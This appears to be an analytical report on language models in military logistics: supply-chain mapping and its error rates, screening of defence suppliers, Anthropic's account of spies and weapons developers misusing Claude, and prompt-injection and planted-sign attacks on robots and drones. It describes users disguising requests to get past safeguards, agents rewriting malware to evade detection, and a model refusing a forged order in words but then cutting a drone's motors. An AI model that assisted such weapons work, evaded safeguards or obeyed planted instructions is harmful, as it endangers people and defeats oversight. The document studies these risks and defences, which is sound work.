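Some chokepoints are visible without this kind of mapping. In fiscal 2023, the Pentagon identified shortfalls in some of the materials it considers strategic or critical. More than 90 per cent of the materials in shortfall had one domestic supplier or none, according to a US Government Accountability Office finding cited by Roberts (2025) in *Utilization of Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Illuminate Supply Chain Risk*.

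A map can also miss the most important firm. The web archive that Köse and colleagues used was missing TSMC because of a technical fault in how it collected pages. They noticed the gap easily because TSMC is one of the best-known companies in the industry, and they added its press releases themselves. Probably nobody would have noticed if the missing firm had been the only foundry that casts a certain missile part.

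### Checking by hand

An analyst can't check hundreds of thousands of links, only the few that would change a decision. Checking is much faster if the software stores the evidence for each link. *LLM Latent Edge Measurement* (2026), which extracts links from company filings for investors, keeps the exact words that support each link and records whether it is explicit in the filing or inferred by the model. An analyst can then read one sentence instead of a 200-page report, and start with the inferred links.

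Fukada and Mizuno keep each source's web address and grade the source by type. Their map of listed Chinese firms has 61,086 links. Keeping only links from company websites, official bodies and trusted financial news leaves 27,790, and keeping only those from company websites leaves 327. The grades help in deciding what to check first. But a company's own website can be out of date and a blog can be right, and Fukada and Mizuno warn that the grades don't measure accuracy.

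Reading the supporting sentence also won't reveal that a document is false and was planted to distort the map. For important links, the analyst needs a second source independent of the first. A defence buyer has a very good one in the drone maker. The buyer can phone to ask where the motors come from, and the contract can require the maker to answer.

### How complete are these maps?

Precision is the share of reported links that are right, and recall is the share of true links that the map reports. The studies measured them in quite different ways, and one measured neither. The table includes an earlier study, *Supply chain mapping through retrieval-augmented generation* (Jackson, Saénz and colleagues, 2025), which used SEC filings and earnings calls to map 8,341 links around the electronics manufacturers Foxconn, Flex and Jabil. Its scores come from Köse and colleagues' account of it.

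| | Source of the links | Precision | Recall | How measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Köse and colleagues | semiconductor firms' websites | 88% | 70% | 100 pages labelled by people |
| Jackson and colleagues | SEC filings and earnings calls | about 83% | below 20% | as cited by Köse and colleagues |
| Qi and colleagues | web pages on chip-making equipment | 66% | 62% | 82 relationships checked by a language model; 10 pages read by a person |
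| Fukada and Mizuno | search results for 130,685 Chinese firms | not measured | not measured | size compared with a database of official disclosures |

Köse and colleagues' 70 per cent is recall per page, which means that the model found a relationship on about 70 per cent of the sampled pages that contained one. The figure doesn't cover relationships that no page mentions. To get some idea of those, they compared their map with S&P Capital IQ, a commercial database. For the firms that appear in both, the map has 1,692 supply links and the database has 3,031, but only 380 links are in both, so the map contains about one in eight of the database's links.

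The small overlap allows a rough estimate of how many links there are in total. Ecologists count fish in a lake by marking a first catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the second. If the two lists of links were independent samples, the total would be about

1,692 × 3,031 / 380 ≈ 13,500

and the map would have found 12.5 per cent of it. The samples aren't really independent. Well-publicised links are more likely to be in both lists, which makes the estimate too low, while false links and different spellings of a firm's name make it too high. But the true recall is clearly a long way below 70 per cent. Köse and colleagues agree that they found only a small part of the network. They cite tax records from other research, which suggest that firms have 30 to 50 trading links on average and that around 55 per cent of links change from one year to the next. A map needs constant updating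 even if it was complete when somebody drew it.

Qi and colleagues' program found 19 of the 195 equipment makers on a list they used for comparison. It visited only 144 pages, at a cost of four cents, so a longer search would find more. They also used software that predicts missing links from the shape of the network, but later rounds of the search found none of the 60 links it predicted. The map had only two supply links, so the software had very little data to learn from.

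Fukada and Mizuno's map is by far the largest. For each company, they ran five searches and gave an open-weight model only the snippets of text that appear under the search results. For listed firms, they got 9.3 times as many relationships as are in the standard Chinese database, which typically includes only a firm's five largest suppliers and customers. Huawei has 1,610 links in the new map, which also includes unlisted firms, compared with 29 for the best-connected company in the database.

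It is hard to know how many of those links are real. In a trial with 100 listed companies, Fukada and Mizuno also had the model read the full web pages, which produced an average of 697 relationships per company instead of 35. Listed companies are large, and the figure includes partners and members of the same corporate group, so it should be well above the 30 to 50 in the tax records. But false links would also raise the figure. Checking a few hundred links by hand would have shown what share were real.

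Three of the four studies used small or old models. Current models would probably read the pages better, which would raise precision and recall per page, but they would help less with finding links that companies don't disclose.

### A chain of three links

Missing links do more damage the deeper the buyer looks. Suppose a map has 80 per cent recall, which is better than any of the studies achieved. The chain from the magnet factory to the army has three links: magnets to motors, motors to drones, and drones to the army. If the map finds each link independently, the chance that it contains the whole chain is

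0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

or about 51 per cent. The buyer will miss nearly half of such chains, although four out of five links are on the map. At 70 per cent recall, the chance falls to 34 per cent. Knowing the first link from the contract helps, since only two links are then uncertain, and at 80 per cent recall the chance rises to 64 per cent.

The same multiplication applies to false links. If 88 per cent of reported links are right, all three links in a reported chain will be right only about 68 per cent of the time. The map is therefore least reliable at the third tier, where a buyer knows least and most needs it.

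In practice, the errors tend to cluster, because how much a company publishes affects the chance of finding every one of its links. More chains are therefore mapped completely than the calculation suggests, but the missing ones are concentrated among secretive companies, and defence suppliers are probably more secretive than most.

### Screening 43,000 suppliers

The US Defense Logistics Agency (DLA), which buys fuel, food and spare parts for the armed forces, has an easier task, because it only needs to know which of the firms it deals with are untrustworthy. According to press reports, its AI has found 19,000 high-risk suppliers among 43,000. Roberts, the DLA's chief information officer, writes more cautiously on the agency's website that its supplier-risk models have analysed 43,000 vendors and identified more than 19,000 as "potentially high risk".

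Roberts gives no indication that these are language models. He calls them Business Decision Analytics models and says they look for suppliers of counterfeit, substandard or overpriced items. Software can do this from prices and delivery records, without analysing any prose. *DLA applying AI to supply chain risk management, warfighter readiness* (Reece, 2025), an article on the same website, doesn't mention a language model in the screening either. The figure is therefore evidence that the US military uses AI to screen suppliers, but not that it uses language models to do so.

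The screening has led to at least one guilty plea. Information from the models triggered an investigation of a supplier that had certified that its parts for US weapon systems complied with American procurement law, while having them made in Turkey. But Roberts gives no error rates, and one conviction isn't enough to tell how many of the other 19,000 firms deserve suspicion.

An example shows why error rates matter. Suppose that 2 per cent of the 43,000 suppliers are bad, and that a screen correctly classifies 90 per cent of the bad suppliers and 90 per cent of the good ones.

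| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad suppliers | 774 | 86 | 860 |
| Good suppliers | 4,214 | 37,926 | 42,140 |
| Total | 4,988 | 38,012 | 43,000 |

The screen flags 4,988 suppliers, of which 774, or 16 per cent, are bad. It is right 90 per cent of the time, but good suppliers are so much more common than bad ones that most of the firms it flags are good.

The list would still be useful. An investigator would find a bad supplier 2 per cent of the time by picking at random and 16 per cent of the time by working from the list. A second screen with the same accuracy would cut the list to 1,118 names, of which 697 (62 per cent) are bad, if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. A language model that reads court records and news stories could serve as the second screen, since it would use different evidence. If the agency stopped buying from everyone on the first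 list, it would lose thousands of honest suppliers and create new shortages.

The DLA's list has 19,000 names, far more than the one in the example, and includes 44 per cent of all its vendors. If only 2 per cent of vendors were bad, fewer than 5 per cent of the names on the list would be correct, even if the screen caught every bad vendor. Either a very large share of the DLA's vendors are bad, or most of the flags are false alarms, or "potentially high risk" just means that somebody should check the vendor. The last explanation seems the most likely.

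Another Pentagon agency, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, is interested in hidden relationships between firms. It uses AI tools to examine the contractors that supply the US military and gets extra data from commercial aggregators, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon Using AI to Protect Supply Chains*. The agency hasn't said whether the tools include language models or how often they are right.

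### The same map in an attacker's hands

An enemy can use a supply-chain map to find the factory an army can't do without, just as the army can. The hostile analyst in scenario B, trying to find out who makes a certain missile part, would follow the same steps as the buyer. Fukada and Mizuno warn that deeper versions of their technique could aid economic coercion or help people evade sanctions.

An incomplete map is much more useful for attack than for defence, however. Suppose there are five chokepoints in the third tier, each at the end of a separate chain of three links, and the map has the 51 per cent chance calculated above of finding each whole chain. A buyer who wants to protect all five has a 3.5 per cent chance of seeing all of them, while an attacker who needs only one has a 97 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

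False links reduce an attacker's advantage somewhat. A buyer who follows up a false link wastes a phone call, but an attacker who acts on one may spend months on a factory that has nothing to do with missiles. The attacker can't check with the missile maker, and would also have to find out whether the factory is replaceable, which is rarely clear from public documents. An attacker may therefore prefer to steal this information from someone who already has it, as in the Russian theft of drone makers' supplier data. A buyer that has built a good map should protect it more carefully than the documents it came from.

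The documents are hard to protect because each one is harmless on its own, and no single author sees what they reveal together. For example, a contract notice might name the company that makes a missile's fuel pump, a trade magazine might mention that this company buys its castings from a small foundry, and the foundry's planning application might say that it has only one furnace. Together, the three documents would show that the missile depends on that furnace. Security officials call this the aggregation problem.

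Putting such facts together used to take analysts a lot of time, and language models are getting better at it. *Helicase* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents 80 supply-chain questions, of which the 20 hardest require combining obscure facts from several sources. One asks for all of Procter & Gamble's hair products that contain both panthenol and biotin, and for the suppliers those products share. The paper's system, also called Helicase, uses several agents to search the web and build a small map for each question. It scored 0.85 out of 1 on the hardest questions, on a measure that combines precision and recall for both firms and links. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.63 without web access, and two simpler agents with web search scored 0.32 and 0.39.

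These scores don't show that an elaborate system like Helicase is necessary. The simpler agents used a weaker model than Claude, and Long and colleagues didn't test a leading model with web search, which most people would try first. They also wrote the questions themselves and had another language model mark the answers, although they checked a sample of its marks and agreed with more than 90 per cent.

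Helicase was also worse at justifying its answers than at finding them. On 20 questions that each asked for one obscure fact, such as who mainly supplies McDonald's with potatoes for its fries in the US, it got every answer right but gave suitable sources for only 65 per cent. An analyst checking the other 35 per cent by hand would have to start again. All the questions are about food, cosmetics, cars and electronics, and the results may not carry over to missiles, whose makers don't have to list what goes into them as shampoo makers do. But Helicase runs on open-weight models, so anyone could try it on missiles.

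Anthropic argues that cost often protects people, programmes and facilities from hostile intelligence services more than secrecy does. The information is available, but paying analysts to search and connect it has been too expensive. In one test in its September report, a model had to work out which accounts on different social networks belonged to the same person, and which people mattered to an investigation. The 200 tasks used invented posts from two fictional protest movements. The typical task contained about 37,000 words, which would take a person around two and a half hours just to read. Claude Mythos Preview completed its assessment in about 11 minutes on average. Kimi K3, the open-weight model, was about as good as the best models at linking accounts in the easy and medium tasks, but fell behind on the hard ones.

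This is only indirect evidence about supply chains, because the test concerned people rather than suppliers. Deciding whether two accounts belong to one person is much like deciding whether two names belong to one firm. Matching firms may be easier, because most of them have a registered name and address and aren't trying to hide who they are. But the test gave the model all the posts it needed, whereas somebody mapping a supply chain has to find the documents first, and the crucial one may not exist. Anthropic also says that the invented posts were not fully realistic, and considers the results more useful for comparing models than for predicting real-world performance.

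Nobody has published a test of hostile supply-chain mapping, so there is no public measurement of how often a language model, or a person using one, correctly identifies a chokepoint in a military supply chain, or of how much better they do than an analyst with a search engine and a commercial database. The extraction studies make it likely that models save a great deal of time, but they don't show that the resulting maps are good enough to act on.

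A defence ministry could measure how much a language model helps map a weapon's supply chain, because it can get the right answers from its suppliers. It would pick a few weapons whose supply chains it knows well and ask two teams to map them from public sources, one with a language model and one without. The ministry would also learn which documents revealed the chokepoints, and could ask suppliers to leave out such details in future, such as the number of furnaces in a foundry's planning application.

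## What hostile users have done with language models

Suspected Russian spies used Claude to help them steal information about a drone maker's suppliers from the drone maker, though such information can also be pieced together from public documents. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes their campaign and other misuse of Claude that Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic picked its most notable and novel cases and warns that they aren't typical. The spies and the weapons developers in the report all used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which are weaker than its Fable and Mythos models.

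### Spies in the drone supply chain

Anthropic calls this group GTG-20006. One of its operators is a Russian speaker who goes by "JackPoterz". Anthropic says its findings fit public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard. The US government has tied Midnight Blizzard to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, according to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The Russian embassy in Washington didn't immediately respond to Reuters.

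The group mostly targeted Ukrainian officials, soldiers and diplomats, but also went after drone technology. Anthropic reports that it copied mailboxes in bulk from at least two makers of drone components, targeted a maker of military drones, and stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system. It spent several days taking the kit apart, which gave it the system's design, parts list and suppliers, and some details of an unannounced product.

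A parts list from the manufacturer's own files is far more reliable than a map made from company websites, but it doesn't identify the chokepoints because it doesn't show whether another firm could make the same part. The mailboxes may have helped show this, since buyers and suppliers discuss delays and alternatives by email.

GTG-20006 also collected information about shipping and trade. It targeted a South-East Asian government body that deals with shipping and ship tracking, and it took registry data on more than half a million companies from a government authority in North Africa. It got into live camera streams, though Anthropic doesn't say what the cameras showed. It tried to reach travelling Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers by hijacking hotel Wi-Fi.

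Claude was involved in almost every stage. It helped to research targets, run phishing campaigns, carry out parts of the break-ins and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When security software detected the group's malware, agents rewrote it until it was no longer detected. The human operators mainly adjusted the agents' instructions. The sorting may be the most valuable part for someone studying a supply chain, because only a few of the many messages in a stolen mailbox name a supplier or a delivery date.

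It isn't publicly known whether Russia used the supplier data. Anthropic counted more than 20 organisations that the group targeted, including some that appeared only in planning or reconnaissance. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) overstates the campaign's scale by saying it "hit" that many.

### Spying on logistics with and without a model

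Russian spies could steal this kind of information before they had language models. The military intelligence unit that targeted firms carrying aid to Ukraine was operating before ChatGPT existed, and none of the methods that American and allied agencies described in its campaign requires a language model.

Claude may have let GTG-20006 do similar work faster or with fewer people, but Anthropic doesn't give the size of the team or say how long such thefts took the group before it used Claude. Microsoft's report on the hotel Wi-Fi thefts, published in July 2026, two months before Anthropic's, is some outside evidence that the campaign was real. But Anthropic cites it for the method of theft, so it is weaker evidence for any estimate of how much Claude contributed.

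Other groups used Claude to collect information that was already public. An Iranian-linked user, GTG-30005, had it help compile targeting handbooks on US naval forces in the region. According to Anthropic, the material included the identifiers that ships and aircraft broadcast, a list of websites that exposed naval movements, and a roster of US personnel taken from the captions of military photographs. The roster is an example of the aggregation problem, since each caption was harmless on its own. The user also gathered published weaknesses in shipboard equipment. Anthropic doesn't report that anyone used the handbooks to attack a ship.

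GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group, included two undergraduates at a university in Hunan. Thirteen of its agents ran on a schedule and downloaded material from public websites, including contract postings on US military and government sites. Other software scored this material and summarised it in the style of intelligence reports. Contract postings can reveal details such as who makes a missile's fuel pump, but it is not known whether the agents found anything that useful.

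### Four attempts at weapons software

Anthropic has investigated users who worked on conventional weapons. It describes six cases but does not say how many users it investigated in total. In four of the six cases, the users wanted software for the weapons themselves.

The group that got furthest, GTG-87001 in northern Yemen, had three programmes: a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 km, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic version. It used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in place of human software engineers to write guidance and control software. It ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but it got others through by disguising its purpose.

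The group test-fired a guided rocket. The test seems to have failed, and within hours the group went back to Claude to ask why. Anthropic found no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon. The failed test isn't enough to judge Claude's code, because the motor or wiring could also have caused the failure, and Anthropic had only a limited view of the programme. The hypersonic missile may have been little more than an ambition.

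Mint's *Anthropic finds Claude AI-assisted missile development activity in Yemen* reports that the group is unidentified but was working in an area where the Houthis operate. The Houthis attack ships in the Red Sea with missiles and drones. If the group was theirs, better guidance would threaten one of the world's main supply routes.

In mid-May 2026, GTG-27005, a small team in Russia that Anthropic thinks were freelancers, began trying to build a swarm of one-way attack drones. It designed the drones to choose targets, including people, and detonate without human approval. Claude wrote and tested code for the core system. The team ran its software in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards, but Anthropic doesn't report a flight. The team claimed funding from the Russian defence ministry, among others, but Anthropic couldn't verify this. Eight of the team's nine accounts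 were used only for ordinary freelance work.

Two cases were in China. In one, GTG-17001, the user wanted approval for a system that defends ships against torpedoes. Claude drafted a specification and a technical proposal of more than 200 pages, then criticised the draft as a hostile reviewer would so that the user could improve the next one. It also wrote parts of the control software and a plan for testing it. Much of this is the kind of paperwork that the Pentagon wants its own staff to do with ChatGPT. Anthropic thinks a Chinese defence manufacturer was behind the case but couldn't identify it, and whether the proposal succeeded is not publicly known.

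The other Chinese user, GTG-17002, built about 16 software modules for jamming radars and suppressing air defences. Claude worked on everything from the underlying logic to the user interface, through 12 versions. Partway through, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including major air bases and a command bunker. Anthropic found signs of a link to Chinese research institutions, among them the army's Academy of Military Sciences. Anthropic doesn't say whether the software's calculations were right or whether the Chinese military adopted it.

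According to Anthropic, the users in these four cases already understood the hardware and had access to it. None closely resembled the armed group in scenario B, which had a dozen quadcopters and one competent pilot. The cases are therefore evidence about what a model adds to an existing weapons programme, but they do not show what it could do for beginners.

### An analyst and a buyer

The other two weapons cases are closer to logistics. GTG-17003, a user in China who claimed to edit a defence intelligence publication and lead a team of three, studied weapons that disable drones with microwaves. One of them had become public only days earlier. The user wanted to identify the device that generates the microwaves and the firm that supplies it, so that China could copy the weapon or find a defence against it.

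This case is almost identical to the hostile analyst's in scenario B. Claude helped rank the possible answers by probability and trace who owned the suppliers, using public reports. It also compiled a 23-page report on another country's microwave weapons and drafted briefings for senior Chinese leaders. Anthropic doesn't say whether the user named the right supplier, and it may not know. The weapon's maker has good reason to keep quiet. The case shows that people use language models to map military supply chains, but not how well it works.

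In Russia, GTG-27006, a self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau, used Claude to help buy goods including German-made magnetic sensors, several thousand space-grade solar wafers and oxygen systems for aircrew. Claude looked for intermediaries in other countries, drafted enquiries in three languages that concealed the final customer, and wrote tender documents. It also wrote briefings in which the buyer openly told a director that the aim was to get around European trade controls. With other software, Claude collected prices for about 40 items per tender.

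In this case, the hostile user was doing ordinary logistics. The buyer said that one order had already shipped, but Anthropic couldn't confirm who all the final customers were. The buyer also said that the sensors were for civilian biomedical work. A filter that blocks questions about warheads won't catch a request for the price of an oxygen mask, and Anthropic admits that such cases are hard to catch because a request for a quotation looks the same whoever sends it.

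### Reports from other developers

OpenAI has published threat reports since February 2024 and had disrupted more than 40 networks by October 2025. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says that hostile users "bolt AI onto old playbooks" to work faster and don't gain new offensive abilities from OpenAI's models. Some of the company's later reports are about propaganda. Its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes Chinese-linked accounts that tried to stir up feeling over data centres and electricity bills. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a fake research centre in Latin America that Russians ran with ChatGPT's help. Neither report is about weapons or supplies. Google has also published on hostile use, but the work that Anthropic cites is about rival companies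 that copy a model by training on its answers.

The six weapons cases therefore rest on Anthropic's account alone. Reuters, CyberScoop and many other outlets covered them, but mostly repeated the same document. The cases don't show that weapons developers prefer Claude to ChatGPT or Gemini, because Anthropic may have looked harder for such cases or been more willing to publish them.

### What a developer can't see

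A developer sees only the work done with its own models, and many hostile users use models from several developers. OpenAI noted this in October 2025, when it banned users who appeared to combine ChatGPT with other companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes the same practice by a Chinese influence operator. The Chinese user who wrote the radar-jamming software ran a second model on an internal network and connected it to the finished program. Anthropic knows about that model only because the user also used Claude.

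Developers have no record of someone who uses only open-weight models on their own computers. Banning accounts also does little to stop a system that is already built. A consultant in Mali built a mass-surveillance platform with Claude's help. Anthropic's ban ended the consultant's work with Claude, but the platform runs on local models and stayed in use. The Yemeni group had also built simulation tools that work offline without Claude.

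The number of published cases is therefore almost useless for estimating how common such work is. A rough estimate would be

total cases = cases found / (Claude's share of such work × share of it that Anthropic catches)

If a third of all cases involved Claude and Anthropic caught half of those, its six cases would imply 36 worldwide. If both shares were a tenth, they would imply 600. Nobody knows either share. Anthropic also chose to describe these six because they were notable, so its report would leave out clumsy or boring attempts, which may be the majority, as well as users who hid well enough to avoid detection.

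Anthropic's identification of users is also partly guesswork, based on their language, working habits, connections and what they tell Claude. Some users lie about who they are, as the one with the torpedo proposal did by posing as a manufacturer in the US defence sector. Sometimes the user doesn't know that Claude is answering. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, of secretly passing some of its customers' requests to Claude. One of those customers was working with data from an agency associated with the Russian defence ministry.

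The weakest part of the evidence is the estimate of uplift. Anthropic says it looks at how AI changes the speed, scale and depth of an operation. These are reasonable measures, but each requires a comparison with the same group working without AI, and Anthropic usually sees a group only while it is using Claude. For example, the company can count the lines of code Claude wrote for the Yemeni rocket, but it doesn't know whether the group might otherwise have hired an engineer.

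Outsiders have questioned Anthropic's judgement on this before. In November 2025 it reported that Chinese hackers had used Claude for a largely automated spying campaign. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports security experts' view that the company had played down the human role. Researchers quoted in *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* thought that agents couldn't yet carry out multi-step tasks without human input, but agents have improved a great deal in the year since. One of the researchers, Kevin Beaumont, also objected that the attackers "aren't inventing something new here". That objection has held up better, and it also applies to most of what GTG-20006 did to the drone makers.

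As with its flight tests, Anthropic has a commercial interest in the conclusions, though admitting that its safeguards let a missile programme through is unlikely to help it commercially. The basic facts of the cases, such as what the users asked for and what Claude produced, are probably right, because the company holds the transcripts and would be badly damaged if a government or another developer exposed an invented case. Its conclusions about who the users were and how much Claude added to their capabilities deserve less trust.

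### Would they have managed anyway?

Most of these users had alternatives. Russia and China have plenty of weapons engineers. The Yemeni group may have been Houthi, and *Assessing the Houthi War Effort Since October 2023* (2024) attributes part of the Houthis' rapid military development to close mentoring by Lebanese Hezbollah and Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The Houthis were already hitting ships with missiles in 2024. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) sums up the hacking cases under the heading "Cheaper attacks, not new ones". Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence, said AI was making state surveillance cheaper without changing whom governments target.

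Engineers who can write guidance software are scarce and expensive. Anthropic, on the other hand, argues that models are removing this bottleneck, so more groups will be able to develop precise weapons, though it accepts that materials and manufacturing equipment will remain an important limit for now. In Yemen, Claude was doing work that the group would otherwise have needed programmers to do. Klein also told Reuters that the models would have been worse at improving drone or missile software a year earlier. If he is right, OpenAI's October 2025 remark about old playbooks may already be out of date.

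These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because "managed anyway" leaves out how soon and with what resources. Suppose a group needs three years to develop a rocket motor and two years to write the guidance software, and does both at once. A model that cuts the software work to six months doesn't get the rocket finished any sooner, because the motor still takes three years, but it does free the programmers for another project. If the motor takes only one year, the same model gets the rocket finished a year sooner. Working out how much Claude helped the Yemeni group therefore requires knowing what else the group was waiting for, and Anthropic couldn't see that.

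Language models can help spies sooner than weapons builders, because spies don't have to wait for hardware such as a motor. Much of their work is reading and sorting stolen email, which a model can do immediately. This is a reason to expect more uplift from GTG-20006's methods than from the Yemeni group's, although the weapons cases sound more alarming. It also suggests that, in the near future, spies who use models to read stolen email are a greater threat to firms that make drone parts or carry military cargo than groups that use models to design rockets.

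Better evidence could come from recovered weapons, which investigators from governments and the United Nations already examine. If they found guidance software in a rocket and compared it with Anthropic's transcripts, they could tell whether code written by Claude had ever been used in flight. Dated versions of a group's software would show how quickly the group progressed before it had Claude, while it had Claude, and after it was banned. The period after the ban would be an imperfect comparison because the group might have regained access. In a separate case, an operator whose accounts Anthropic banned in May 2026 regained access within days.

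A controlled trial would give cleaner evidence of the uplift, which Anthropic can only infer. Researchers could give engineers of similar skill a harmless task with the same difficulties, such as landing a weather drone at a marked point in wind, and randomly assign them to work with a leading closed model, an open-weight model or no language model. The uplift would be the difference in performance between the teams with a closed model and those with none. The teams with an open-weight model would show how much of that uplift would remain after a ban. That probably depends on the task. In Anthropic's simulated flights, the open-weight Kimi K3 followed an ordinary route as accurately as Opus 5, but it hit a parked vehicle in only 15 per cent of launches, against 80 per cent for Opus 5.

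## Attacks through the data a model reads or learns from

An attacker may be able to disrupt an army's language model by putting a document, a sign or a radio message where the model will read it, without having a model of their own or a password to the army's network. A logistics agent reads many documents written by outsiders, such as suppliers' quotations and emails. Contractors may enter data in the same stock and road databases as soldiers. An agent that directs drones also reads camera images and messages from the aircraft.

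Material a model reads may contain an instruction that the model follows, which is called prompt injection, or a false claim that it accepts. Data poisoning means planting false or harmful material in the data a model learns from or looks things up in.

### Why a model can't separate instructions from data

When a supply officer asks an agent to summarise a supplier's email, the harness joins the request and the email into a single text, which the model continues one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The harness can mark where the email begins, and developers can train models not to follow instructions that come after the mark. This helps, but the mark is also just text, and it doesn't guarantee that the model will not follow those instructions. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes an official of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre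 (NCSC) as saying that for a model "there is only ever 'next token'".

SQL injection is an older problem that looks similar but has a proper fix. An attacker types a database command into a web form, and badly written software runs it. Programmers prevent this by sending their own command and the form's contents to the database separately, so the database never treats the contents as a command. Language models have no separate channel for data. The Record repeats the NCSC's example of a job application with hidden text that causes recruitment software to approve the candidate. A supplier could try hiding similar text in a quotation.

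The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* concludes that prompt injection will remain a "residual risk" that no product can fully remove. Even if a model follows the instructions in only one planted email in a hundred, an attacker can keep sending them until one works.

### Planted signs in front of robots

Researchers fooled robots' vision systems before robots used language models. *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) traces these attacks back to 2017 and 2018, when printed patches and altered stop signs made image software misidentify objects. When a language model plans the robot's actions, a written sign can also change what the robot tries to do.

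Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested this with misleading signs on two drone tasks, one driving task and a small robot car. They used GPT-4o and a small open-weight model, InternVL2.5. The table shows how often the model gave the answer the attacker wanted, with the rate when no sign was present in brackets.

| | GPT-4o | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a roof for a drone's emergency landing | 71.4% (0.0%) | 52.2% (21.9%) |
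| Picking out the vehicle a drone should follow | 91.0% (0.0%) | 66.5% (15.0%) |
| Driving decisions | 81.9% (2.1%) | 51.3% (33.1%) |
| Robot car, sign on another vehicle | 87.8% (4.3%) | 54.3% (17.4%) |
| Robot car, sign beside the route | 92.5% (4.3%) | 42.1% (17.4%) |

The first three rows come from images that the researchers had not used when designing the signs. In the driving task, the sign raised InternVL2.5's error rate by only 18 percentage points, because the model was often wrong without it. The robot-car figures have margins of error of up to 18 points either way. Burbano and colleagues also ran the landing task as a continuous simulated flight. Without a sign, the drone always chose the clear roof, but with one it went to a roof covered in debris in 92 per cent of runs.

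GPT-4o's written reasoning included a warning that driving the robot car forward could cause a collision, but the model then instructed the car to proceed because of the sign.

The vehicle-following result suggests a weakness in one safeguard for the sergeant's water delivery, the marker that the drone's camera must recognise before the drone releases its load. If a language model identifies the marker, a false one may be enough to make the drone drop the water in the wrong place, so the radio call from the post is the better check.

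Samarakoon and colleagues ran many more trials on a simpler task. They photographed a table of plastic fruit and vegetables with a printed note on it and asked three models how a robot arm should sort the items, though the arm never moved. The notes changed the plan as the attacker intended in 27.0 per cent of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0 per cent with the open-weight Qwen3-VL-32B. A harmless note had no such effect on any model.

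Each model's 1,800 trials with misleading notes were 180 combinations of note, layout and command, each repeated ten times. Repeating the same question about the same photograph adds little information, so the figures are less precise than the number of trials suggests. The averages also combine notes with very different success rates. Notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked, while notes that claimed some authority worked on GPT-4o and Gemini more than half the time. Stating the sorting rule in full didn't protect the models. Gemini followed the notes about twice as often when its operator spelled out the rule as when the operator just named the basket.

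*Devil in the Lens* (2026) uses 600 images to study how planted text affects models used with wearable cameras. Navigation and safety judgements were among the tasks the text disrupted most, and models with stronger reasoning weren't necessarily more resistant.

Ramos Silva and Burke found a case in which reasoning did seem to help. They gave eleven models a forged emergency order to cut a simulated drone's motors, climb far beyond its limit and erase its flight logs. They tested each model five times on each of two autopilots. Grok 4.20 cut the motors all ten times with reasoning turned off and refused all ten times with it turned on. The other models resisted, except that GPT-5.2 once rejected the order in words but then called an emergency stop that cuts the motors.

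These models were much newer than GPT-4o, so the result is encouraging. But the forged order was blatant and arrived as the operator's own message, so a model that passes this test may still be fooled by a plausible sign in a camera image.

Many attacks on robots have been tried only in simulation. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) lists at least 39 studies and records where each tested its attack. PINA, an attack on navigation agents, was tested only in simulation, while Blindfold also worked on a real robot. None of the results above involved a military drone.

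### Filtering out the signs

Samarakoon and colleagues tried three defences against the same notes. The table shows how often the notes still succeeded.

| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Telling the model to ignore text in the picture | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Having the model check the plan in a separate call | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
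| Blanking out all text before the model sees the picture | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Blanking out the text worked every time, but a robot that can't read would be of little use in a warehouse full of labelled crates and would miss real warnings.

Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, measured this trade-off in seven models, using both misleading signs and helpful ones, such as a notice that a microwave is out of order. In one comparison, GPT-5 with no added defence followed none of the misleading signs but heeded only 3.7 per cent of the helpful ones.

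In the defence that Chang and colleagues propose, one model reports what the signs say, a second judges whether to heed them, and a third makes the plan. No model tested with this defence followed more than 3.3 per cent of the misleading signs. Chang and colleagues claim that models still follow over 95 per cent of the helpful signs, but that holds only for the four closed models. The three small open-weight models followed 91, 90 and 38 per cent of the helpful signs. A force that wants to run its own small model on a vehicle should therefore test it with both misleading and helpful signs.

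The second model can reject a sign that makes no sense in its surroundings, but it has much less evidence for detecting a forged sign with exactly the wording a real one would have.

### The bridge that was open all along

Suppose twelve trucks have to take food to a camp. The direct road crosses a bridge and takes two hours, and the detour takes four. The evening before, somebody adds a forged notice to the shared road database that the bridge is closed for repairs. The agent finds the notice, sends the convoy by the detour and drafts a message warning the camp that lunch will be late.

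The agent has worked as intended, because a planner should avoid closed bridges. The notice is data containing a false claim and no instruction, so separating data from commands doesn't help.

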